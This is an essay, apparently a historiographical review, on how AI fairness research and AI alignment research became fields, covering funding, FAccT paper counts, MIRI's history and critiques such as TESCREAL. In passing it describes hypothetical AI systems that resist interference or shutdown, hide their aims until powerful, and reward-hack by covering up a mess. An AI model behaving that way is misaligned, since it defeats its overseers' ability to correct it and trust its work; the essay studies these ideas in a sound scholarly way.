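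The money came largely from the technology industry. Ito's group at the MIT Media Lab was one of the two main centres of a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance. Most of the fund's money came from two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, and its first director had led Google's public policy on AI. The fund helped pay for the first FAT* conference, according to the 2018 press release, which also lists Google, Facebook, a smaller AI company and the MacArthur Foundation, on whose board Ito sat. Ochigame includes Microsoft among the sponsors, but the release does not, so he may have had a later conference in mind.

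The article's most revealing documents concern a 2018 California law that replaced cash bail with greater use of risk scores. The Partnership on AI drafted a statement to the state's Judicial Council that listed minimum requirements for using such scores responsibly. Ochigame's research group opposed any use of the scores to jail people before trial. One colleague wrote in an internal email that the draft would "validate" risk assessment by treating its problems as technical ones that better data could solve. Ito told a hedge fund billionaire that the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say". In a private meeting in January 2019, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing".

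These emails are good evidence that people inside the Partnership thought it softened criticism, but weaker evidence that anyone planned it that way. Ito also wrote that Suleyman had meant the group to be "much more substantive", and that it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". The bail example has another weakness, because by Ochigame's own account none of the large companies in the Partnership sold risk scores for pretrial decisions. They had no product to protect, although they may have cared about the precedent.

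The timing is the bigger problem for Ochigame's claim that companies "conjured" the field. The Partnership dates from 2016 and the fund from 2017. Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM announced their principles and fairness tools in 2018, when all of them faced public anger over privacy, military contracts, immigration enforcement or policing. This fits the prediction that companies act when they fear regulation. But most of the campaign came after four years of workshops, so companies could have enlarged and steered the field, but could hardly have created it.

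One piece of evidence for the corporate explanation does go back further. Dwork told Ochigame in a 2017 interview that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and that managers at Microsoft encouraged her to study it because the firm was building a new advertising system and wanted a service "free of regulatory problems". If she remembered correctly, Microsoft had a commercial reason to support the 2012 paper. But that reason was fear of the law, so the interview supports the civil-rights explanation almost as much as the corporate one.

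Company researchers also took part from the beginning. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft spoke at the first workshop, and Microsoft's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences* is nearly a transcript of her talk. In 2019 a general chair and a programme chair of the conference worked at Microsoft Research, according to ACM FAccT's *2019 Committees*. Their presence shows that companies had influence, but showing that it changed the research would require comparing the topics studied by researchers with and without company funding.

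Ito and Suleyman did not respond to requests for comment on Ochigame's accusations, and Microsoft declined to comment. The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes wrote of the claim that Ito advised Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on which AI ethicists to fund that this sort of thing surely happens all the time, and in other fields too. If he is right, the practice reflects how academic funding works more than anything particular to AI ethics. It may still have given a few executives a lot of influence over who got hired.

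The Knight Foundation, which supported the fund, gives a rival account. Its 2022 evaluation places the fund's origins in 2016, amid events such as the COMPAS investigation, the Brexit vote and the American presidential election. The backers recalled that AI ethics was then a nascent field. Ochigame, their critic, likewise sees hardly any such field before 2017. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fund seems more important in both accounts if little came before it. Participants also easily date a field from around their own arrival. O'Neil, who left her job in 2011 to study these questions, recalled that as far as she knew nobody else was thinking about them then, although the work on discrimination-aware data mining had appeared three years earlier.

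### What researchers actually studied

Testing the table's predictions about topics requires a count of papers, which Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) provide in *Four Years of FAccT*. On 25 September 2021, they downloaded all 224 papers that the conference had published since 2018, of which 186 were full-length and 38 were extended abstracts.

They then labeled each paper by hand. They began with fairness, accountability and transparency as topics, and took subtopics from the conference's calls for papers. After trying the scheme on a fifth of the papers, they added long-term impact as another topic. A paper could have several labels, so the shares of papers with each label add up to more than 100%.

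| Topic | Share of papers | Most common subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% | Discrimination and group-level fairness |
| Transparency | 26% | Explainability |
| Accountability | 26% | Professional codes and standards |
| Long-term impact | 17% | Trust and disinformation |
| Other, such as privacy | 31% | |

Laufer and colleagues checked the result with two automatic methods. One groups words that tend to appear together, and the other finds clusters of papers that cite each other. Fairness and machine learning dominated in both, although the share of legal, social-science and ethical work grew over the four years.

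About 61% of the papers were in science and engineering and only 10% were in law, which fits the technical-diffusion explanation well. The civil-rights law explanation fits the papers' subject better than their treatment of remedies. Most fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups, the classic concern of discrimination law, but the papers contained little discussion of regulation or its enforcement.

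Journalism influenced which datasets researchers tested their methods on, but not overwhelmingly. Of 75 papers that used an existing dataset, 13 used data from the COMPAS investigation, 14 used a dataset on adults' incomes and 8 used one on German borrowers. The income and credit data date from the 1990s and have no connection with any scandal, so their popularity suggests that convenience mattered as much as news.

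Work on accountability has consisted mainly of technical auditing tools and industry standards, as the corporate strategy explanation predicts. But the technical diffusion explanation predicts the same thing, because engineers tend to build tools no matter who pays them. We therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations from the counts alone.

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied (6.5%). Three-quarters of the respondents had a background in science or engineering. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave an average of 3.95 for how far the conference had exposed them to other disciplines, and 3.11 for how the mixture of disciplines had affected peer review. Some worried about the positions that researchers from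 large technology companies held in the conference. Others feared that companies would adopt narrow ideas of fairness to make existing practices falsely appear legitimate, and one complained that researchers spoke of engineers with "true disdain".

The survey drew few replies, all from people who chose to answer, so it is useful for identifying complaints but not for estimating how common they were. The paper counts are stronger evidence because they cover every published paper, though the labels depended on the researchers' judgement. Laufer and colleagues say they began with the belief that the conference needed more varied topics and politics. Two of them also worked on *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which may have made them quicker to notice a shortage of work on accountability.

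The conference has since grown a great deal. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports that it accepted 325 of 985 submissions for 2026. That is more papers than in the four years Laufer and colleagues studied combined. Authors chose one main focus for each paper.

| Main focus, 2026 | Papers accepted |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 |
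| Power and practice | 40 |
| System development and deployment | 32 |
| Law and policy | 30 |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 |

Law and policy made up about 9% of the papers, close to the 10% that Laufer and colleagues labelled as law. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Laufer and colleagues could give a paper several labels, but nothing in them suggests that legal work has caught up. The new categories can't be used to calculate a share for fairness or accountability, so a proper update would mean coding the recent papers again with the 2022 labels. *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers a longer period, with 692 papers on AI bias, but it leaves out everything before 2015 except one influential paper from 2012, so it can add to what is known about the field's growth but not its origin.

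On the present evidence, the explanations account for different stages of the field's growth. The spread of machine learning produced the researchers whom Hardt and Barocas brought together in 2014, and the two gave concern about discrimination as their reason. The COMPAS investigation then gave the field a famous problem and a dataset, and money from technology companies and investors helped it expand from about 2017. How far the money also changed what researchers studied remains the most uncertain point.

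### Accountability on its own

Work on accountability started in a different field, moral philosophy. In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) developed a paper she had presented to the American Philosophical Association in December 1993. One of her examples was Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that injured and killed patients at several hospitals and clinics. She asked why so often nobody steps forward to answer for harms like this.

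Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability and revisited them in 2022 with Cooper and colleagues. First, so many people contribute to a system that blame is hard to assign. Second, developers speak of "bugs" as if errors were unavoidable. Third, people blame the computer itself, although it is not a moral agent. Fourth, software companies claim ownership of their products while using licence terms to refuse liability. All four barriers would arise even if a system treated every group the same, as with a machine that overdosed every patient equally.

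The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* places Nissenbaum's work among other philosophical writing on responsibility in computing from the late 1980s to the early 2000s. Researchers have recently combined this tradition with one from political science. Mark Bovens, who worried that new public bodies in the European Union answered to nobody in particular, defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face sanctions. Cooper and colleagues use this definition to ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

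Auditing has a separate origin in tests for housing discrimination. By the 1970s, American civil rights groups and government researchers were sending pairs of people, alike except for race, to ask about the same homes, and comparing how landlords and agents treated them. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms in a similar way. Latanya Sweeney had already searched for people's names online and found that names more common among Black Americans more often brought up ads suggesting an arrest record. *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's study of COMPAS were also audits of this kind. Outsiders can audit a system without its owner's cooperation, which makes audits useful when companies are secretive.

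An audit can show that something is wrong, but it cannot make anyone answer for it. Applying Cooper and colleagues' questions to St George's and COMPAS makes the difference clear.

| | St George's, 1986–88 | COMPAS, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is accountable? | The medical school | Unclear: a company made the scores and courts used them |
| For what? | Denying interviews because of sex or race | Wrongly rating more Black defendants as high risk |
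| To whom? | The Commission for Racial Equality | Journalists and their readers |
| Under which circumstances? | The Commission could serve a formal notice under the Race Relations Act | The company chose to reply, and ProPublica could not compel it |

The Commission decided not to serve the notice, but the school cooperated, changed its procedures and offered places to three people it had rejected. The Commission also concluded that everyone who helps select applicants with a program has a duty to find out what the program contains. Many of the staff at St George's did not know, and those who did had not reported the bias. St George's is a better example of accountability than COMPAS, which is a much more famous case in the history of fairness.

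Histories usually treat accountability as part of fairness, partly because the same people and places appear in the history of both. Nissenbaum wrote papers on bias and accountability in the same year, and the two are the opening chapters of a book on human values in design, according to the contents list from CSLI Publications. The 2014 workshop then included both "fairness" and "accountability" in its name. Its questions for researchers covered accurate classifiers without bias, classifiers that people can interpret, and tests of whether a classifier complies with a policy, but not who should be held accountable when it doesn't comply.

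The way researchers select and label papers has the same effect. *Whose fairness?* began with database searches for the word "bias", which would miss a paper on liability for a faulty program unless the paper also used that word. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* sorts its 1,570 papers by domain, demographic group, technology and geography, and none of these categories shows who is accountable to whom. An audit that finds a racial disparity looks like a fairness paper in either collection. Chouldechova and Roth describe FAT* as the result of growing interest in "fairness and transparency", omitting "accountability", which is also in the conference's name.

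## Explaining how alignment became a research field

The founders of the alignment field worried about a machine that nobody had built, whereas the founders of the fairness field could study programs that courts, lenders and employers already used. In the 2000s the alignment field consisted of a small American institute, a research centre at Oxford and some mailing lists. By the early 2020s, leading AI companies were paying people to work on alignment.

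Writers explain the growth of alignment research in three main ways. Insiders say researchers refined a speculative idea until it became a discipline. Some scholars point instead to a close-knit community that recruited and funded its own members. Others trace the field to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature.

All three explanations fit the broad outline, so it helps to test them on one event. The Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI and later devoted itself to the dangers. A good explanation of the field should help explain that change.

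### What the Singularity Institute set out to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the institute now called MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. MIRI's website gives its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". MIRI says that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and that most of its research then turned to alignment. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until somebody solves that problem, so it has little reason to invent a founding goal that makes it look reckless. The early date for the change suits MIRI better, because it also presents itself as one of the first to see the danger.

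Documents from the time show a less orderly change. Most of the dates below come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The 2002 appeal to donors comes from Gleiberman's critical working paper *Effective Altruism* (2023), which quotes the institute's old web pages.

| Date | Document | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | "The Plan to Singularity", which Yudkowsky posted to three mailing lists | A plan to bring about superhuman AI, written before the institute existed |
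| September 2000 | A notice that much of the plan is obsolete | A new strategy within weeks of the founding |
| 2000–2006 | The institute's tax returns | A mission to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| June 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, with guidelines for AI researchers | Concern about how to make such a machine benevolent |
| 2002 | Web pages for donors | A claim that money spent on the Singularity does more good than anything else |
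| 2007 | Tax return | A new statement of the mission |

An American charity files its tax return after the year it covers, so the word "Friendly" in the return for 2000 may reflect what the founders thought in 2001. A mission statement can also stay on the form for years because nobody rewrites it. Timelines Wiki is more reliable for dates than for commentary. Its compilers describe a document from September 2000 as about "human-aligned goals", wording that the institute adopted only in 2014.

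The documents show that the institute changed its aim twice, though MIRI's summary treats the two changes as one. At first it mainly wanted to build a superintelligence soon, but by June 2001 it wanted to build a benevolent one. Later it gave up building one and studied the dangers of anyone doing so. Burden et al. admit that it is "not clear exactly when" this second change happened. The tax returns suggest that it came no earlier than 2007, and according to Timelines Wiki the institute turned to mathematical research on safety in 2013.

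Yudkowsky's reason for the change of 2000–2001 is much better documented than his reason for giving up on building the machine. In essays written years afterwards, he described a "naturalistic awakening" in which he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Building one quickly would be the best course if it were bound to be good, but without that guarantee somebody would first have to find out how to make it good. The essays are recollections, but *Creating Friendly AI* confirms that he was working on the problem by 2001.

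### A maturing idea

Burden et al. present the history of alignment as the history of an argument that begins in earnest with I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Meeting that condition is the problem of alignment, which Good did not solve.

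Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up the argument in 1993. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used "singularity" for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast. Vinge popularised the term and added that the result might be the "physical extinction of the human race". The futurist Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, looked forward to the singularity, which he expected in 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared their belief to belief in the Rapture.

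In the second era, starting around 2000, Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to reason about AI systems as agents that choose whatever action has the highest expected value. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition" and offered it as a design philosophy, without saying how much agreement would be enough.

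Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory, and it prevents people from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Telling it to stop at one million does not help, because it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps using resources to recount.

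The example rests on two general claims. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to survive and gather resources, because it needs both to achieve the goal. Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a machine kind. Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion about a decade earlier, and it led the Singularity Institute to turn to Friendly AI.

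The third era begins just after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. By then deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on many examples, had greatly improved image recognition and game playing. Researchers could now run experiments on the kind of system that might become dangerous. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, for instance, tests whether a program in a tiny simulated world avoids damaging things on the way to its goal, and standard algorithms did badly on this test.

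Researchers also began to challenge the older arguments. Ben Garfinkel pointed out that most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but engineers do not build planes that way. Similarly, most possible goals would lead a machine to seek power, but this does not show that the machines people choose to build will do so. Burden et al. partly accept this point, but reply that a machine could hide its aims until it was powerful enough to act on them, so people might not notice the problem in time.

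The story is informative, but some of its words imply a judgement. Burden et al. call the early speculations "nascent stirrings of the alignment problem" that "set the stage" for academic work, and say that thought about AI risk "matures". To mature is to become what one was always going to become, so a reader who learns that Good's idea matured into alignment will easily assume that Good was on his way there and that the later version is better. If the chapter said "changed" instead, it would describe the same events, but Burden et al. would have to argue that the change was an improvement.

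They could defend part of this claim. Garfinkel's objection and the gridworld experiments are advances on an argument that nobody had tried to test. The evidence for an "academic discipline" is weaker. On whether AI will advance suddenly or pursue its own goals, they mostly cite blog posts, forum posts and reports from research institutes. These may contain good arguments, but a discipline usually has journals too.

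A slip in their numbers also makes the third era look more dramatic. The text says that the computing power used to train leading systems has doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, but the graph's caption gives a doubling time of 5.7 months until about 2015 and 9.9 months after that. Over three years, doubling every 3.4 months means growth of about 1,500 times, while doubling every 5.7 months means about 80 times. Computing power grew quickly on either figure, but the caption shows growth slowing just as their third era begins, while the text has it continuing at the same rate.

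The idea-centred explanation accounts well for the Singularity Institute's turn to Friendly AI, which followed from an argument that Yudkowsky had come to accept. It accounts less well for the institute's founding. Burden et al. state that the institute's mission in 2000 was to build "safe advanced AI", whereas MIRI says the original goal was to accelerate AI development. Putting "safe" into the original mission hides this change of position by the field's first organisation and makes the history look like the steady growth of a small concern into a large one.

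### A built community

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how people came to work on AI safety. An epistemic culture is the set of practices a community shares for producing and accepting knowledge. The paper argues that several overlapping groups merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". The groups were interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously).

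*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography based on observing the places where the AI safety community works. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed said the group started its research in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and looked at who did AI safety work. A linked project examined what alignment researchers do in their jobs, according to Princeton CITP, the centre where Ahmed was based.

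The study covers four sites, and each does something different for the community.

- **Forums and career advice** bring people in. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and decides to work on AI risk.
- **Forecasting** puts dates and probabilities on advanced AI, which makes the problem seem urgent.
- **Research papers** circulate on the forums, often without peer review, so people can build on one another's work within days.
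- **Prize competitions** offer money to anyone who will take up the community's questions, including people who have never worked on them.

These sites reinforce one another. A forecast on a forum may persuade a student to change careers, and the student may later write a paper that other forecasters use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that people in this arrangement who rely heavily on trust and reputation may all make the same mistakes. It proposes rules for documenting and checking research so that outsiders can challenge the results.

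Ahmed told Overthink that the community drew on its own philanthropies, individual technology billionaires and a great deal of voluntary labour. Some of the money reached universities through grant programmes at the National Science Foundation. Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed in November 2022 when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards, which suggests that it did not depend on a single donor. But other wealthy donors remained, so the collapse does not show that the community could have managed without them.

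Starting with Bankman-Fried's fund may have influenced the findings. He was an effective altruist, so researchers who begin there will meet many effective altruists. A study that began with authors at machine learning conferences might have found more people who worked on the same problems but had never visited the forums. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they leave parallel communities aside. Without a comparison, it is hard to know which practices are peculiar to AI safety, since fairness researchers also had workshops, rich backers and a reading list.

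Ahmed is open about her sympathies. She once worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and she told the podcast that institutions "so quickly fell for this hype". *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the editors of the special journal issue in which the study appeared, who argue that a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say about the industry. This background does not undermine the description of the four sites, which members of the community would mostly recognise. But it does mean that readers should not take "epistemic community" as a polite way of saying that the members are wrong, since physicists also learn from teachers, trust their colleagues and compete for money.

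The community developed too late to explain the Singularity Institute's first change. In 2000 people discussed superintelligent AI and existential risk on mailing lists such as SL4, but effective altruism did not yet exist under that name and the large funders had not arrived. The community explains much better why Yudkowsky's change of mind mattered to anyone else. Someone with the same idea but no funding, forum or workshops might have left only a few web pages. In 2005 the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the investor Peter Thiel matched donations of up to $100,000. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote the essays that led to the forum LessWrong, and MIRI says he wrote them partly to build the field. MIRI began holding workshops in 2013 and paid for groups around the world to hold their own.

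### A political descent

Ahmed and colleagues largely take the community's moral convictions in the 2020s as given. Historians of political thought have tried to trace where those convictions came from. Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, follow transhumanism from the First World War onwards and treat it as a body of political ideas with sharp internal disagreements.

This history begins with two British socialists of the 1920s, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Both thought that science could remake human beings, and Bernal imagined grafting machinery onto people and sending their descendants into space. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. In the late 1980s, Max More and Tom Bell founded extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism centred in California, whose followers wanted technology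 to advance quickly without government interference. By then, transhumanism had moved from socialism to liberalism, from Britain to the United States, and from biology towards computers.

Bostrom belonged to this world but disagreed with the libertarians. In 1998 he helped found the World Transhumanist Association, partly to win academic respectability, and in 2005 he became director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In his writing on existential risk, he gave a reason for government, which More had rejected. People usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by trial and error, but they can't do this when a single error could kill everyone. Companies also earn little by preventing a disaster that might happen decades later. Bostrom therefore wanted states to coordinate, and thought that preventing extinction could justify overriding a country's sovereignty.

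On this account, concern about AI risk arose partly from an argument among transhumanists over whether markets could manage the future. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) finds three ideas of how a posthuman future would come about: through the individual, the market, or a calculation of everyone's interests over the long term. The title borrows from an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, also by Taillandier, traces how transhumanist visions moved from utopias to warnings of catastrophe.

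Gleiberman draws a harsher conclusion from some of the same history and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, transhumanists found that open enthusiasm for remaking humanity put people off, so they presented their technologies first as a way to save lives and then as dangers that required careful management. She argues that the emphasis on safety disarmed critics, since the people promoting AI had already admitted that it might be terrible. It also made AI seem inevitable by shifting the question from whether to build it to how to build it safely.

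Her best document is a 2002 strategy paper in which James Hughes, another transhumanist, advised the movement to drop its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. The paper is direct evidence that at least one prominent transhumanist saw safety as a way to gain support. Hughes may still have been sincere, since people often recommend popular policies that they also believe in.

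She also treats Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" as central. Bostrom calculated that settling our region of the universe one second sooner would create more than 10²⁹ additional human lives, but he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. If a spacefaring civilisation could flourish for a billion years and produce the same amount of good every year, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of the total. Extinction would lose all of it, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would do as much good as starting ten million years sooner. Someone who accepts this reasoning can go from wanting AI quickly to wanting it safely without changing their underlying values.

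Something of this kind may have happened at the Singularity Institute, but neither document can have caused its first change, because Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, before Hughes gave his advice and about two years before Bostrom's paper. The institute's web pages from 2002 also count against the claim that safety was a new disguise, since an organisation trying to hide its enthusiasm would have taken them down. The institute had already published on the dangers by then, but it was still promising donors that the Singularity would deal with cancer, hunger and poverty.

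Gleiberman's case for continuity of purpose is stronger. She quotes Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, who wrote in 2018 that never building advanced AI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. Bostrom told a newspaper in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". But both said so in public, which doesn't fit the idea of a Trojan horse. And MIRI now demands that everyone stop AI development until alignment is solved, which would delay the transhumanist future indefinitely if nobody solves it.

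These accounts are less independent than they look. Gleiberman thanks Taillandier for comments on an earlier version, and Bell and Taillandier cite Gebru and Torres on the funding of contemporary transhumanism. Gleiberman, however, describes a plan, while Bell and Taillandier describe related ideas that conflict with one another.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the most ambitious version of the case. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that superhuman AI is coming fairly soon), cosmism (a close relative of extropianism), rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking), effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined it while Torres was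 editing a series called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century". Their 2024 paper appeared in the same journal issue as the study by Ahmed and colleagues.

The paper asks why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's own research institute, DAIR, the reason is a set of values with roots in eugenics.

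1. The seven sets of ideas belong together as one bundle.
2. The bundle descends from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
3. It supplies much of the motive for building AGI.
4. The eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the effort, which harms marginalised groups and concentrates power while its leaders talk of safety.
5. Nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety, so researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead.

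The evidence for personal connections between the seven groups is good. Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians' mailing list, and Bostrom was among the Extropians who founded the World Transhumanist Association. The link between Wiener and Yudkowsky has no such documentation.

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the groups share an ideology. Brennan compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, both of whom Gebru and Torres place in the bundle. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that delay leads to deaths. They share some assumptions, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that human minds are not unique. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions about elections and free speech, and it would be strange to explain what a Republican does by citing beliefs that Democrats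 hold too. Gebru and Torres allow for some variety. Globaia's digest of their paper notes that many people linked to these ideas do not hold all of them, and that their claim is about what drives the race to build AGI.

The second step is partly right. Bell and Taillandier confirm that Haldane and Bernal favoured eugenics, and Haldane wanted to prevent the births of an "inevitably inefficient one per cent". He also accused mainstream eugenicists of using obsolete biology to justify inequality between races and classes. Ahmed points out that *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for desirable traits. The hope of improving human beings therefore does link the book to these earlier writers, but the fear of uncontrollable machines has a different origin. Good's argument concerns machines that design machines and does not depend on any claim about human breeding. Vinge took the argument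 from Good, and the Singularity Institute took its name from the idea Vinge had popularised.

Profit is a simpler explanation for the pursuit of AGI than the ideology Gebru and Torres propose. Ahmed reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at every economically valuable task. An investor with no interest in a posthuman future could want such systems for the money. Ideology may have mattered more when AGI looked unprofitable and only believers would work on it, and profit may have become the main motive later. To find out, a historian needs to know what the companies' founders said to each other at the time, which isn't recorded in transhumanists' published essays.

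Gebru's own earlier research weakens the fourth step. The people who built the biased face-classifying programs she tested for *Gender Shades* were not trying to create a posthuman civilisation, and neither was Dr Franglen at St George's. Biased data and careless testing can produce discrimination without any link to eugenics. To show that the link adds something, Gebru and Torres would need to find harms that are worse or different in systems built by people from the bundle.

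The last step is the most persuasive and depends least on the history. An engineer can test a bridge because somebody has specified the load it must carry, and nobody has specified AGI in that way. This would be true even if every member of the seven groups had always opposed eugenics. Alignment researchers can reply that they do test defined properties, such as whether a program avoids side effects in a gridworld, but passing such a test is weak evidence about a system that can do almost anything.

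### Whether a shared origin discredits a claim

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed correlation and regression, were leading eugenicists. Darlington's four rules for a fair test are all formulas for a correlation, and the eugenicist origins of correlation don't make those rules any less correct.

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan, a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre on existential risk, examines the alignment problem through religion. Critics often accuse people who fear AI of having a secular faith, with a god and an apocalypse, and Moynihan agrees that the resemblance is striking. Late medieval theologians worried about a God of unlimited power whom no moral rule could bind, and they distinguished what God actually does from the much wider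 range of what God could do. Moynihan likens this distinction to the one between an aligned and an unaligned superintelligence.

He then turns to an older dispute about such resemblances. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was an illegitimate copy of the Christian belief that history leads to salvation. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress came instead from people's experience of accumulating knowledge. Blumenberg thought the idea was sound but that people had asked too much of it. Christianity had led Europeans to expect an answer about where history was going, and when the Christian answer failed, they stretched the idea of progress to fill the gap.

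Moynihan thinks people should be suspicious of the hope that an aligned AI will settle every human question for good, because it resembles the religious promise of a millennium. But he insists that this resemblance does not show that AI's risks are unreal. Extinction also differs from an apocalypse, in which good finally triumphs, because it would leave nobody to care.

The origin of a claim matters more when the claim rests on intuition. Anyone can check whether a machine with a goal will resist being switched off by examining the argument or running an experiment, so Bostrom's views on human enhancement make no difference. No experiment can test the claim that trillions of future people in space should count for more than people alive today, and a person may find it obvious mainly because everyone around them does. Learning that this intuition is common among transhumanists and rare elsewhere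 is a good reason to reexamine it, though not a refutation.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will put it first, and others will worry more about something like climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. This goes too far, since Brennan also says that longtermism "may rearrange our priorities". Two people could agree that AI has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction this century and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, because only one of them counts future generations fully. If the chance were one in ten, both would probably be alarmed, and their philosophical difference would matter much less.

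### The move into company laboratories

Alignment was still a marginal subject when the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the conference a landmark and lists what soon followed: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, and a conference at Asilomar in January 2017 whose principles several thousand AI researchers signed. OpenAI was founded at the end of 2015 with the stated aim of building AGI for everyone's benefit.

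In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with Dario Amodei, then at Google, as first author. The paper defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour and sorted their causes into five research problems, using an office cleaning robot as the main example.

| Problem | What could go wrong with the robot |
|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because going round would take longer |
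| Reward hacking | It covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one |
| Scalable oversight | Its owner cannot check every decision it makes |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Change of surroundings | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made alignment research respectable to people who found superintelligence embarrassing. The paper argued that accidents could be studied without invoking extreme scenarios, and it used the language of ordinary machine learning. Several of its problems were old. Its cleaning robot that hides a mess resembles Bostrom's paperclip machine, because both earn their reward without doing what anyone wanted. A student could now work on such problems for a doctorate without first accepting Good's argument about an intelligence explosion.

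Burden et al. do not discuss the paper, which is surprising because it fits their account so well. They do describe *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which tests for side effects, reward gaming and unsafe exploration. They say little about the companies beyond noting that these "have also begun to investigate safety issues and the alignment problem". But their explanation implies a reason for the companies' involvement. If alignment had become an experimental subject, its researchers needed capable systems to experiment on, and companies owned the most capable ones. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago an academic could train a language model on a handful of processors. Researchers therefore had little need for company computers in 2016, when a gridworld could run on almost any computer, but needed them much more once they wanted to study large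 language models.

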